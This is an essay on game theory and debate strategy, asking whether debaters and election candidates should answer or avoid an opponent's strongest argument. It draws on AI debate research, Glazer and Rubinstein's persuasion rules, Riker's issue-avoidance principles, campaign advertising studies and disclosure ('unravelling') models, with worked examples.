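# Do debaters avoid an opponent's strongest arguments when only one side can win?

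## The debate game and the ways of not answering

In a judged debate, two people or teams argue for opposing positions and a third party decides which did better. School and university tournaments work this way, and court cases and televised election debates come close to it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge who would struggle to settle the question alone, and the winner earns the reward. Speaking time is short in all of these, so a debater who has just heard a damaging argument has to choose between using the next few minutes to answer it and using them to talk about something more comfortable. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out which is better.

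The judge may be a person, a panel, an electorate or an AI model, and usually knows less than the debaters do. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judging model reads the question and the transcript but cannot see the background text. Limits on length vary. University debaters get seven minutes under the World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), and judges disregard anything said after seven minutes and fifteen seconds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the AI debaters had three rounds and a word limit, and each had to defend an assigned position to the end.

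Zero-sum judging means scoring in which whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, write the condition as u2 = −u1, where u1 and u2 are the two debaters' rewards. Suppose the question is how likely a claim is to be true. Debater 1 answers 1 (certain), debater 2 answers 0 (impossible), and the judge ends up at 0.7. In the paper's scoring, a debater's reward is the opponent's distance from the judge's final belief minus the debater's own distance, so debater 1 gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and debater 2 gets −0.4. Scoring is also zero-sum when the judge simply names a winner, who gets +1 while the loser gets −1. Neither rule rewards a debater for helping the judge understand the question. A candid reply to a good point can therefore make the question clearer and still lower the debater's reward, if it moves the judge towards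 the opponent.

A best reply is the move that does best against a particular move by the opponent. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and better in at least one case. Both terms are easiest to see in a toy game. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a listener who must choose between two actions. Five facts bear on the choice, and each is equally likely to favour either side. The listener would go with the majority if he knew all five, but only the debaters know them. Each debater may show him one fact in their own favour, and it must be hard evidence, which a debater can withhold but cannot fake.

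The verdict then depends on a persuasion rule, which maps what the debaters said to the judge's decision. Under one rule that Glazer and Rubinstein consider, if debater 1 opens with any of the first four facts, debater 2 wins only by answering with the next fact on the list. Suppose facts 1 and 3 favour debater 1, while facts 2, 4 and 5 favour debater 2. Debater 2 then does best by answering fact 1 with fact 2 and fact 3 with fact 4. Silence loses to both openings, because in the model a debater who raises nothing loses. Always answering with fact 2 wins against fact 1 and loses to fact 3, so silence is a dominated strategy. But always answering with fact 5 does no better than silence under this rule, even though fact 5 is true and favours debater 2, because it also loses to both openings.

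### The strongest argument and the soundest one

The strongest argument is the one that moves this particular judge most. Kovařík and Carey measure the strength of independent pieces of evidence by how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false, on a logarithmic scale. Evidence that is four times as likely under one answer as under the other shifts a judge from even odds to four to one, or from 50% to 80%. The argument's strength is the size of that shift, whichever side it helps.

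Soundness is different from strength. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, but it may still fail to persuade a judge. WUDC warns debaters that an unexplained mention of the Laffer curve means nothing to most listeners. An unsound argument can also be very strong. *Judge Academy*, training material for the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), where two teams compete and one wins, gives an example. One team claims that Britain built a million electric cars last year, and the other team does not challenge the claim. A judge who knows that the real figure is 39,000 is not supposed to mark the argument down for it, because judges are to assess the debate that took place.

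Kovařík and Carey build the same gap into their model. One debater points to an unlikely problem that would be fatal to the true answer if an equally unlikely fix did not exist. The judge's estimate drops at once to zero and recovers only if the other debater uses a round to reveal the fix. In harsher versions of the model, a single misleading point takes several rounds to explain away. If the judge runs out of patience first, the wrong impression stands. A debater who avoids the strongest argument is therefore sometimes avoiding a bad argument that would take too long to refute, rather than the truth.

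### Five responses

The plainest way to avoid an argument is to say nothing about it, which makes it a "dropped" argument. WUDC accepts silence on claims that are both seriously implausible and marginal to the speech, particularly when stronger material is available. It adds that speakers cannot expect the judges to refute claims for them. That guidance does little to excuse dropping the strongest argument, which is by definition not marginal to the judge who heard it. AI judges can have similar instructions. The prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs the judging model to check whether each rebuttal directly addresses the opponent's claim and to deal with every dropped argument.

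Debaters can change the subject instead of staying silent. Clayman's *Answers and Evasions* (2001) opens with a media adviser coaching Bill Clinton's running mate during a commercial break. "Don't be afraid to turn their questions," the adviser says, suggesting that he respond to a question about abortion with a statement about the new direction for the country. The change of subject can also be slight. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) told 38 students in Tel Aviv that an opponent had just proved that education in Bangkok had got worse, and asked which one city with improving education would make the best counterargument. Half chose Manila, and at most 21% chose each of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although all four cities are equally relevant to the question. The students were guessing what would persuade an audience, and nobody measured whether it did. Still,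 their answers suggest that people rank off-topic replies by how far they are from the topic.

A debater can also answer a weaker version of the argument. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, the philosophers Aikin and Casey (2016) distinguish three forms. A straw man distorts what the opponent said, and a hollow man is an argument that nobody on the other side made. With a weak man, the debater picks a real but feeble argument from the other side and refutes it fairly, without mentioning the good one. This is harder to catch because it needs no distortion, as *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), an earlier conference paper on the same subject, points out. Judges do not always penalise these tactics heavily. In one of WSDC's training examples, a speaker finds the right issues, answers them mostly with straw men, and makes the issues feel important through emotive description. The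 speech loses marks for content, gains them for strategy and style, and ends up average or slightly above.

These three responses are all avoidance, since each leaves the argument unanswered, and skilled speakers mix them. *Can't answer?*, by Bull and Strawson, covers the 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions in Theresa May's first term, from July 2016 to April 2017. She replied to only 11% of the questions from Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition. She mostly evaded them covertly, by ignoring the question, modifying it, or implying that she had already answered it. The figure is evidence of how common avoidance can be in adversarial politics, but since no judge names a winner at Prime Minister's Questions, it doesn't show that avoidance helped her.

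Engaging with an argument means replying to its substance, which a debater can do by conceding the point and outweighing it. WUDC's example is a debate on whether assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy. The opposition argues that assassination breaks international law. The government agrees, but argues that illegal acts can still be legitimate. Since both sides now accept the illegality, more detail about it doesn't help the opposition, which has to show why illegality should decide the matter. WUDC counts the government's reply as rebuttal, a term it uses broadly for any material showing that an opposing argument is wrong, irrelevant or "comparatively unimportant". The ban on conceding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers only the assigned statement as a whole, so its wording would still let a debater concede a single point.

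Direct rebuttal is what most people mean by answering an argument. The debater attacks the reasoning or gives a new explanation of why the conclusion is false. Of the five responses, only direct rebuttal tries to show the judge that the argument itself fails, and a debater facing a sound argument may not be able to use it.

### A worked example

How these responses compare depends on five quantities. The following illustration is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the judge gives the opponent s points for their best argument if the debater leaves it alone. Silence adds a penalty c, because some judges hold a missing reply against the debater. A reply removes a share r of the argument's force. But it also adds salience, the weight a topic has in the judge's decision because people have talked about it, which increases the argument's force by a proportion k. The reply also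 takes time the debater could have used to make a new point worth a.

An unanswered argument then costs s + c. An answered one costs (1 − r)(1 + k)s, and the debater also goes without a. Answering is the better choice when

s + c − (1 − r)(1 + k)s > a.

With s = 6, r = 0.3, k = 0.5 and a = 1, the debater does better to ignore the argument if the judge attaches no penalty to silence. The argument does 6 units of damage when ignored and 0.7 × 1.5 × 6 = 6.3 when answered, so replying makes things worse even before counting the lost fresh point. If the penalty is 2, ignoring the argument does 8 units of damage. Answering now reduces the damage by 1.7, which is more than the 1 that the fresh point would have brought, so the debater does better to answer. The table adds the lost point to the damage from answering and includes a reply so poor that it removes nothing.

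| Penalty for silence (c) | Cost of ignoring | Cost of answering, r = 0.3 | Cost of answering, r = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 7.3 | 10 |

When c is greater than a + ks, which is 4 with these numbers, ignoring the argument is worse than even the poorest reply. Ignoring would be a dominated strategy if this were true of every argument the opponent might make. If it is true of only some, ignoring is a bad response to those but may still be the best response to others.

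The quality of the available reply matters most when the penalty is small. With no penalty (c = 0), a reply has to remove more than a third of the argument's force to offset the attention it draws, and more than four ninths to make up for the lost point as well. Many debaters will not have such a reply to the opponent's best argument, particularly if it is sound. Covert avoidance also makes sense in these terms, because a debater who refutes a weaker version of the argument may escape most of the penalty if the judge doesn't notice, without drawing attention to the stronger version.

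The scoring is zero-sum in every row of the table, but the right move changes from row to row, so whether to answer depends on the judge's rule as well. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that a silent debater loses, which amounts to an unlimited c. WUDC tells judges that an unrebutted argument stays as true as when its speaker presented it. Taken alone, that instruction means c = 0, but WUDC judges also give credit for engagement as such. The value of a fresh point also depends on the judge. WSDC describes a new argument that skips the other side's most important rebuttals as new but "not strategic". The sum is a simplification because it adds up points as if the margin mattered, whereas a judge who names one winner cares only about who is ahead at the end. A debater who is far behind may therefore sensibly gamble on a reply that would usually fail.

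There are three views on what a debater should do, and each depends on a different guess about these quantities. Some think avoidance works because they expect k to be large, since discussing a topic raises its weight in the decision. Others think silence loses because they expect c to be large, since a judge who believes the debater would have answered if an answer existed will take silence as an admission. Still others think a debater should reply selectively, because s, r and a differ from one argument to the next and nobody has time to answer everything.

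## The case for avoidance: discussing a topic raises its weight

People who favour avoidance think replying to an argument usually does more harm than good because it draws attention to the argument. Most of their work concerns elections, which suit this view well because candidates don't have to discuss the same things.

### Riker and the ratification campaign

William Riker, a leading figure in applying rational-choice theory to political history, developed the idea from the 1787–88 campaign over the US Constitution. Federalists wanted the states to ratify it, and Antifederalists opposed them. *The Strategy of Rhetoric* (Riker, 1996) covers the campaign nationally and in Massachusetts, Virginia and New York.

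He drew two principles from it, which Amorós and Puy (2007) restate in *Dialogue or Issue Divergence in the Political Campaign?* Under the dominance principle, a side with a clear advantage on an issue keeps emphasising it, and the other side abandons it. Under the dispersion principle, both sides abandon an issue on which neither has a clear advantage. A candidate therefore does best to stay silent on the opponent's best issue.

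The ratification campaign fits this fairly well. *Comment* (Tulis 1991), a critical response to Riker, quotes Riker's summary that the Federalists campaigned against "the crisis of the status quo" and the Antifederalists against the proposed reforms. Antifederalists warned that a consolidated national government would threaten liberty, while Federalists warned of what would happen without one. Both sides were arguing about the same document, but each preferred to attack on the issues that favored it.

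Riker called this manoeuvre "heresthetic" and distinguished it from rhetoric, which is persuasion. A candidate using heresthetic leaves voters' opinions alone and tries to change which of those opinions decides the vote. Gschwend, Stoetzer and Zittlau (2014), in *Why don’t you talk about policy?*, argue that changing what voters think of a candidate is much harder than changing how much weight each consideration carries, because candidates cannot escape their biography and reputation in a few weeks. There is also evidence that these weights can change. Amorós and Puy cite several studies from 1987 to 1993 in which political communication changed how prominent a consideration was in people's minds, an effect known as priming.

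The ratification campaign is weaker evidence that avoidance wins votes. Tulis points out that Riker assumes politicians already adopt the best strategy. Under that assumption, their behaviour cannot test whether their strategy was good. The Federalists did win, but Tulis cites the historical work of Gillespie and Lienesch, who think the Federalists' strident newspaper campaign in four states hurt their cause and nearly prevented ratification.

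### Why two candidates would never share an issue

Petrocik (1996) gave the dominance principle a modern form in a study of US presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. A party "owns" an issue when voters think it is better qualified to handle it. Each party should keep the campaign on the issues it owns and stay away from the ones its opponent owns. Burdina (2008), in *'Wave riding' or 'Owning the issue'*, reports that Petrocik expected some dialogue on issues that neither party owns, such as how well the government has performed, whereas under Riker's dispersion principle both sides leave such issues alone.

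Simon (2002) turned the idea into a formal model. As Burdina describes it, candidates' positions are fixed and known to voters, and each issue's importance depends on how much the two candidates together spend discussing it. Each candidate then talks only about issues where voters already prefer their position, so there is no dialogue. Simon's reason, according to Amorós and Puy, is that no issue can benefit both candidates.

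A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Candidate A leads by 3 points on taxes, and candidate B leads by 3 points on health. The voter multiplies each lead by the weight of the issue:

margin = 3 × (weight of taxes) − 3 × (weight of health).

A wins if the margin is positive and B wins if it is negative. Both issues start with a weight of 4. Each candidate has four units of speech, and each unit adds 1 to the weight of the issue it is about, no matter who is speaking or what they say.

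If A spends all four units on taxes and B spends all four on health, both weights rise to 8 and the margin is zero. If A instead moves one unit to health to answer B, the weight of taxes is 7 and the weight of health is 9, so the margin is 21 − 27 = −6 and B wins. The reply adds 3 points to B's side, and A gives up the 3 points that the unit would have earned on taxes. The table gives the margin when each candidate spends everything on one issue.

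| | B talks about health | B talks about taxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A talks about taxes | 0 | +24 |
| A talks about health | −24 | 0 |

A unit of speech on taxes moves the margin by 3 points in A's favour, and a unit on health moves it by 3 points in B's favour, regardless of what else anyone has said. A therefore does better by talking about taxes and B by talking about health, whatever the other does. Talking about the rival's issue is a dominated strategy, so the two candidates never discuss the same thing. The dispersion principle follows too. If the candidates are level on a third issue, such as defence, a unit of speech on it gains neither of them anything, while each could gain 3 points by talking about their own issue.

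All this assumes that what the candidates say makes no difference. Suppose instead that A's one unit on health also reduces B's lead there from 3 to 3 − d. The margin becomes 21 − 9 × (3 − d), or 9d − 6. The reply is worth making if d is more than two thirds of a point, which is about 22% of B's lead. If health had started with a weight of 20 instead of 4, the same reply would have to remove only 8% of the lead, because each point A removes would count 25 times instead of 9.

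This counts against the case for avoidance, since an opponent's strongest argument probably already weighs heavily with the judge. The extra attention from a reply then matters less, and even a partly successful reply achieves more. But the result depends on each unit of speech adding a fixed amount of weight. If attention instead multiplies the weight by a fixed proportion, as in the previous section's illustration, a heavy argument also gains more from the attention, and the advantage of replying to it disappears.

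According to Burdina, Simon's model allows dialogue as an exception when one candidate is lying or has nearly unlimited resources. Exposing a lie can change what voters believe, whereas an ordinary reply in the model cannot. A very rich candidate can presumably answer the opponent without neglecting better issues.

### When one side leads on everything

Some candidates trail on every issue. Suppose A leads B by 5 points on taxes and by 2 on health. In the simple model, B loses ground by talking about either issue but loses less by talking about health, so B talks about health while A talks about taxes, and each still avoids the other's issue.

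Gschwend and colleagues get the same result in a model where candidates choose how to divide their emphasis between policy and "valence", meaning personal qualities such as honesty and experience. Voters weight policy by the average emphasis the two candidates give it. A candidate should stress policy if their policy advantage is greater than their valence advantage, and valence if it is smaller. If the two advantages are equal, emphasis makes no difference.

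Amorós and Puy reach a different answer by counting the votes of an electorate that disagrees. In their model, voters' opinions are spread evenly over two issues. Each voter backs the party whose positions are closer to their own, and campaign spending on an issue makes voters give that issue more weight. Amorós and Puy take their main terms from international trade theory. A party has an absolute advantage on an issue if it would win a majority when voters cared only about that issue. Its comparative advantage on an issue is the share of the vote it would win if only that issue mattered, minus the share it would win if only the other issue mattered.

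When each party has an absolute advantage on a different issue, each spends all its money on its own issue whatever the other does, as in Simon's result. When one party has an absolute advantage on both issues, the parties still spend on different issues if its comparative advantage is large. If that advantage is small, in every equilibrium there is some chance that both parties spend money on the same issue.

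Their formula for party A's share of the vote makes the difference easier to see. Let m1 and m2 be the shares A would win if only issue 1 or only issue 2 mattered, and let T be the weight of issue 1 divided by the weight of issue 2. When A leads on both issues, the parties are equally far apart on each, and T is not extreme, A's share is

1 − (1 − m1)(1 − m2) − T(1 − m1)²/2 − (1 − m2)²/(2T).

Suppose A would win 60% of the vote on either issue alone. When the issues count equally (T = 1), the formula gives A 68%, because some voters who dislike A's position on one issue still support A for its position on the other. A therefore wants the two issues to have similar weights, while B wants the election to be about either issue alone.

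If each issue starts with a weight of 5 and each party has one unit to spend, B gains by copying A. When they spend on different issues, both weights rise to 6 and A's share is 68%. When B joins A on issue 1, the weights become 7 and 5 and A's share falls to 67.1%. A would then want to move to issue 2 to restore the balance, and B would follow. In equilibrium, A divides its money between the issues and B picks one at random, so both parties always spend on at least one issue in common.

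If A would instead win 90% on issue 1 and 55% on issue 2, A gets 84.9% when the parties spend on different issues and 87.6% when B joins A on issue 1. B should therefore avoid issue 1, as Riker's dominance principle suggests.

Applied to debate, the model supports changing the subject only when the debater is ahead on another one, or at least much less far behind. A debater who is losing about equally badly on every point has no safer subject to switch to, and may end up discussing the same points as the opponent. Amorós and Puy also find that parties become more likely to discuss the same issues as both parties' campaign funds grow.

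### What candidates have done

Campaign records do not support the strict prediction that rivals never discuss the same issues. *Avoidance or Engagement?* (Sigelman and Buell, 2004) examined statements by the major-party presidential candidates and their spokespeople in US elections from 1960 to 2000, and found that the two sides usually gave the issues very similar emphasis. *An Examination of Issue Convergence in Candidate Television Advertising* (Kaplan, Park and Ridout, 2006) studied US Senate campaigns from 1998 to 2002 and found more overlap than earlier research had suggested.

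Issue ownership also has trouble explaining which issues candidates discuss. Burdina cites an analysis by Petrocik and colleagues of television ads and nomination speeches from presidential elections between 1952 and 2000. Both parties talked more about Republican-owned issues in every campaign except 2000, when George W. Bush and Al Gore both talked more about Democratic-owned ones. In 2004, Bush and John Kerry both gave most attention to war and terrorism, which were Republican-owned issues. One explanation is that candidates talk about whatever voters are already worried about, even if the other party owns the issue.

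The best recent evidence for avoidance comes from *Dialogue in Political Advertising* (2024). Anderson, Ciliberto and Leyden used records of 3.9 million broadcast television ad airings in US House and Senate races from 2012 to 2020, and grouped the issues into seven themes, such as economic policy and law and order. They measured overlap by adding up the smaller of the two candidates' spending on each theme and dividing by the sum of the larger amounts. If the Republican spends $60 on the economy and $40 on defence, while the Democrat spends $20 on the economy and $80 on social welfare, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Candidates who spend the same amount as each other on every theme score 1.

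Both candidates advertised in only 29% of races. The table breaks down the figures by each race's competitiveness rating from the Cook Political Report, an election newsletter.

| Race rating | Races where both candidates advertised | Average overlap in those races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid (safe for one party) | 12% | 0.18 |
| Likely | 70% | 0.26 |
| Leaning | 89% | 0.30 |
| Tossup | 96% | 0.34 |
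| All | 29% | 0.26 |

To judge whether 0.26 is low, Anderson and colleagues simulated candidates who had the same budgets but split their money across the seven themes at random. The average overlap in the simulations was 0.47. They conclude that candidates strategically avoid dialogue, although about one race in ten had more overlap than its simulation.

But that benchmark is high because the simulation assigns each dollar separately, which spreads a normal budget almost evenly over all seven themes. Real candidates may concentrate on a few themes for reasons unrelated to the opponent, such as wanting a short message that voters will remember. If two candidates with equal budgets each picked three of the seven themes at random and split their money evenly among them, their average overlap would be 0.30. This is close to the real figure, and unequal budgets would bring it closer. Overlap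 would therefore be low whether candidates avoided each other's themes or simply ignored each other.

The pattern across races is harder to explain by avoidance. Candidates in tossup races have the most to lose from a mistake, yet they share more issues with their opponents than candidates in safe races do. Money may be part of the reason. Burdina reports that Kaplan and colleagues found more shared issues in campaigns with more money, as Amorós and Puy's model predicts. Outside groups, such as political action committees, overlapped much less on issues than the candidates did. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these groups may have aims other than winning the race, such as raising money on a single issue, so their very low overlap may not be a strategy for winning votes.

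Gschwend and colleagues tested the salience argument more directly by estimating each candidate's advantage separately from their advertising. They used a 2008 survey to predict how each House candidate would do if voters cared only about valence or only about policy. Candidates with a valence advantage tended to run fewer ads about policy, as the model predicts. However, the survey and the ads come from the same campaign. Incumbents also tended to have the valence advantage, and they may talk less about policy for other reasons, such as having a record of service to advertise.

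All of these studies cover American contests between two main parties. With three or more serious parties, a candidate who damages one rival may mostly help another, so the derivation above would need to be modified.

### Sharing a topic without answering

Candidates can have high overlap without answering each other. In the 2014 race for Virginia's second congressional district, Suzanne Patrick and Scott Rigell had an overlap of 0.70, higher than in almost any other race that Anderson and colleagues studied. But when they divided the campaign into six two-week periods, the overlap was zero in four of them. Both candidates spent roughly 15% of their budgets on ads about government, but never in the same two-week period. Many studies measure overlap across a whole campaign, which can make candidates seem to be answering each other when they aren't.

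Even ads that run in the same week may have little to do with each other. Anderson and colleagues' data record which issues an ad mentions, not the candidate's position on them. Their environment and energy theme includes the BP oil spill, global warming and the Keystone XL pipeline. If one candidate talks about the spill and the other about the pipeline, they count as overlapping although neither has responded to the other. According to Burdina, Simon defines dialogue more strictly, requiring a candidate to respond to the opponent's claims. Under that definition, candidates could show the high similarity that Sigelman and Buell found without ever engaging with each other.

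The opposite mismatch can also occur. A candidate accused of cutting defence might run an ad conceding the cut and arguing that the money was better spent on schools. Coders could file the ad under social welfare, although the candidate was answering the attack.

Overlap is also weak evidence that voters learn anything from the exchange. *Competition and the Dynamics of Issue Convergence* gives the usual argument for overlap, that voters can compare candidates more easily when they discuss the same issues. But *Issue Convergence Is Nothing More Than Issue Convergence* tracks ads week by week in the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns and finds that dialogue, as researchers currently define it, is as likely to harm voters as to help them. An LSE article (2014) on the same campaigns adds that people with little interest in politics seem to get confused when both candidates discuss an issue,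 and that misinformation misleads them more easily.

The distinction between topics and arguments matters even more in a formal debate, because the motion fixes the topic. Two debaters can spend an hour on the same question while each ignores the other's best argument. The salience view could still apply, since a judge may give more weight to an argument that has taken up more of the hour. But staying silent is unusually easy in campaign ads, where a candidate can leave an attack unanswered without having to face the person who made it. In a debate, the opponent often speaks next and can tell the judge exactly which arguments went unanswered.

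## The case for engagement: silence read as an admission

The case for engagement is that a sensible judge who hears no reply to an argument may conclude that no good answer exists, since a debater who had one would presumably have given it. Around 1980, economists worked out this reasoning for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. It applies to debates only if the judge can make certain assumptions about what the debaters know.

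### How suspicion forces disclosure

Suppose a debater is defending a school reading programme that the opponent has just claimed failed. The debater has hard evidence, an independent audit that graded the programme on a scale from 1 (a failure) to 5 (a success). The judge knows that the debater has the audit and starts by treating every grade as equally likely. The debater wants the judge's estimate of the grade to be as high as possible.

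If debaters stayed silent whatever the grade, the judge would learn nothing from silence and would estimate the average grade, 3. But a debater with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show the audit. A judge who realises this will take silence to mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Now a debater with a 3 does better to show the audit too. The same reasoning then applies to a debater with a 2, so the judge ends up taking silence to mean the worst grade, 1.

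| Grades that silence could mean | Judge's estimate after silence | Grades worth showing instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this "unravelling". The judge can assume the worst about anything the debater withholds, without going through the steps. Against such a judge, showing the audit gives the same result as silence if the grade is 1 and a better result otherwise, so always staying silent is a dominated strategy and even a weak answer is better than none.

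The argument comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), which credits Grossman with essentially the same proof. In Milgrom's version, a salesman earns more commission the more the customer buys, and his reports may be vague but never false. If he says that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard, the buyer assumes that it only just meets the standard. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism" and shows that the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

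The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never accepts a buyer's estimate lower than the one full disclosure would produce. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so the estimates can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they always match the estimate that full disclosure would produce.

A buyer could also resolve to ignore whatever the salesman reports, and the salesman would then have no reason to report anything useful. Milgrom rules this out because a buyer acting in his own interest wouldn't ignore precise and relevant information. Tournament judges, however, have to follow rules they may not have written. WUDC instructs them that an unrebutted argument stays as true as when its speaker presented it. That instruction could stop a judge from acting on a suspicion that a debater who ignored an argument has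 no answer to it.

Milgrom's result also requires that talking be free and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Debaters have limited speaking time and rarely face a judge who can tell when they are leaving something out.

Milgrom accounts for limited time in a second version of the model, where the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Suppose the reading programme ran in five schools, each with a separate audit, and the debater has time to show two. If those two have grades of 5 and 4, the judge can conclude only that no other school scored above 4. Silence about the other three is still slightly bad news, but it is far from an admission that the programme failed in all of them.

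If a debater has time for three replies and uses them all on minor points, ignoring the opponent's best argument, the judge can infer that a reply to that argument would have been less persuasive than the three given. The weaker those three replies were, the more this inference hurts the debater.

### Opposed debaters and a trusting judge

Unravelling needs only one speaker if the judge is suspicious enough. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between speakers is not generally enough to produce the same result when the judge is unsophisticated. If the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need to be sophisticated or to know much about the subject beforehand.

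In the audit example, suppose both debaters have a copy of the audit, and the judge is so trusting that silence never changes the estimate of 3. The debater defending the programme will show the audit if the grade is 4 or 5. The opponent, who wants a low estimate, will show it if the grade is 1 or 2. If the grade is 3, neither gains by showing it, and the judge's estimate is already correct. So the judge always reaches the right grade without being suspicious of anyone.

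This result is encouraging for debate as a way of informing a judge, because zero-sum judging makes the debaters' interests as opposed as they can be. But it shows only whether somebody raises an argument, not whether anybody answers it. If the grade is 1, the opponent raises it and the judge believes it. The judge then reaches the right answer even if the defender has no reply. Staying silent doesn't hurt the defender in this example, because the audit has already weakened the defender's case as much as it can.

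The defender would reply if there were a good reply. If the auditors had tested the wrong pupils, for example, the defender would say so to help their own side, just as the opponent raised the audit to help theirs. So competition leads the defender to answer an argument when they have hard evidence against it and enough time to present it. If time is short, they may instead present stronger evidence about something else.

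### When the judge doesn't know what a debater has

The main objection to reading silence as an admission is that a debater may be silent because they have nothing to show. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considers an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. As Glazer and Rubinstein describe the model, each party may or may not learn whether the right amount is above or below various levels. The parties can withhold what they learn but cannot falsify it, and the arbitrator doesn't know how much either has learned. Shin writes that the unravelling argument "has no force" in this setting. In one equilibrium, each party reports only its good news.

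The inference from silence weakens quickly when this uncertainty is added to the audit example. If only the defender might have the audit, as before, and there is a 50% chance that they do, there are ten equally likely cases, since each of the five grades can occur with or without the defender having the audit. The defender is silent in all five cases without the audit, where the grades add up to 15, and in the two cases where they have an audit with a grade of 1 or 2. The judge's estimate after silence is therefore 18/7, or about 2.57, which is higher than either grade the defender is hiding.

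| Chance that the defender has the audit | Grades the defender withholds | Judge's estimate after silence | Drop from the starting estimate of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 2.94 | 0.06 |

Silence is evidence against the defender in every row, so a careful judge should still penalize it somewhat. But a 10% chance that the defender has no audit reduces the penalty by about a third, and a 50% chance reduces it by more than three quarters.

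An opponent doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose each side independently has an even chance of having a copy. The defender shows a 4 or a 5, the opponent shows a 1 or a 2, and the judge's estimate stays at 3 if neither shows anything. If the grade is 5 and only the opponent has a copy, the opponent keeps quiet and the judge never finds out. Overall, the judge gets the grade wrong 40% of the time. Milgrom and Roberts's encouraging result for opposed parties doesn't hold here because the side an argument would help may not have the evidence to raise it.

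The judge can make a better estimate by considering how likely each debater is to have the audit. If there is a 90% chance that the defender has it and only a 10% chance that the opponent does, the estimate falls to about 1.8 when both stay silent. Their silence counts mostly against the defender, who was much more likely to have the audit.

This suggests that in an ordinary debate, the penalty for not answering an argument should depend on how predictable it was. A debater who had weeks to prepare should have expected the best-known objection to their position, so a judge has good reason to think that silence means they found no answer. The inference is much weaker if the opponent produces an obscure statistic for the first time. An opponent's strongest argument will often be predictable, which supports the case for engagement, but some arguments are strong because the other side didn't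 expect them.

### One fact each

The audit debaters have time to show all their evidence, but in Glazer and Rubinstein's toy debate each debater can show only one of the five facts. The judge knows that both debaters know all five, so Shin's objection doesn't apply. But the two facts they show are not enough to settle who has the majority.

Each fact can favour either side, which makes 32 equally likely combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for persuasion rules that lead the judge to the wrong verdict in the fewest combinations. The following rule is one of them.

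| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 wins only by replying with |
| --- | --- |
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or fact 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or fact 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or fact 4 |

Suppose facts 1 and 4 favour debater 1, while facts 2, 3 and 5 favour debater 2, who therefore deserves to win. If debater 1 opens with fact 1, debater 2 has to reply with fact 2. Facts 3 and 5 are equally true and equally favourable, but debater 2 would lose by replying with either. If debater 1 opens with fact 4, debater 2 can win with fact 2 or fact 5, though not with fact 3. Debater 2 can beat either opening, but whether a reply wins depends on which fact debater 1 opened with.

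Suppose only facts 1 and 2 favour debater 1, who opens with fact 1. The only winning reply is fact 2, which debater 2 doesn't have, so debater 2 loses despite having facts 3, 4 and 5. Debater 2 also wrongly loses if only facts 3 and 4 favour debater 1, who then opens with fact 3. Debater 1 wrongly loses if only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour debater 1, because debater 2 can use fact 2 or fact 4 to beat any opening. The verdict is right in the other 29 combinations.

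Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule for this kind of debate leads to at least three mistakes. They also compare such debates with two other formats that let the judge hear two facts.

| Format | Best rule | Mistakes in 32 combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debater 1 speaks, then debater 2 replies | The rule above | 3 |
| Only debater 1 speaks and shows two facts | Debater 1 wins if both come from facts 1 to 3, or if they are facts 4 and 5 | 4 |
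| Both speak at the same time | Debater 2 wins if their fact is next to debater 1's, with the five arranged in a circle | 5 |

The figure of five for simultaneous debate is an average, because under the best rule ten of the combinations become guessing games that each debater wins half the time. In these games, each debater's best choice depends on what the other is about to show. Letting debater 2 hear the opening before choosing a reply removes the guesswork, and the judge also learns something from that choice.

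This is evidence that replies help a judge, but the advantage is small. A debate with a reply gets only one more combination right than a speech by debater 1 alone, an improvement of about 3 percentage points. Glazer and Rubinstein don't claim to have a general theory of debate, and a model with only five facts can't show how large the advantage would be in a real debate.

### Why a distant reply counts as an admission

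Glazer and Rubinstein justify the rule, which may seem arbitrary, that fact 2 answers fact 1 but fact 3 does not. They work out what the judge should believe when both debaters play well. Suppose debater 1 opens with the first fact that debater 2 cannot beat, or with the first fact in their favour if debater 2 can beat them all. Debater 2 replies with the first fact that wins or, if none does, with the first fact in their favour.

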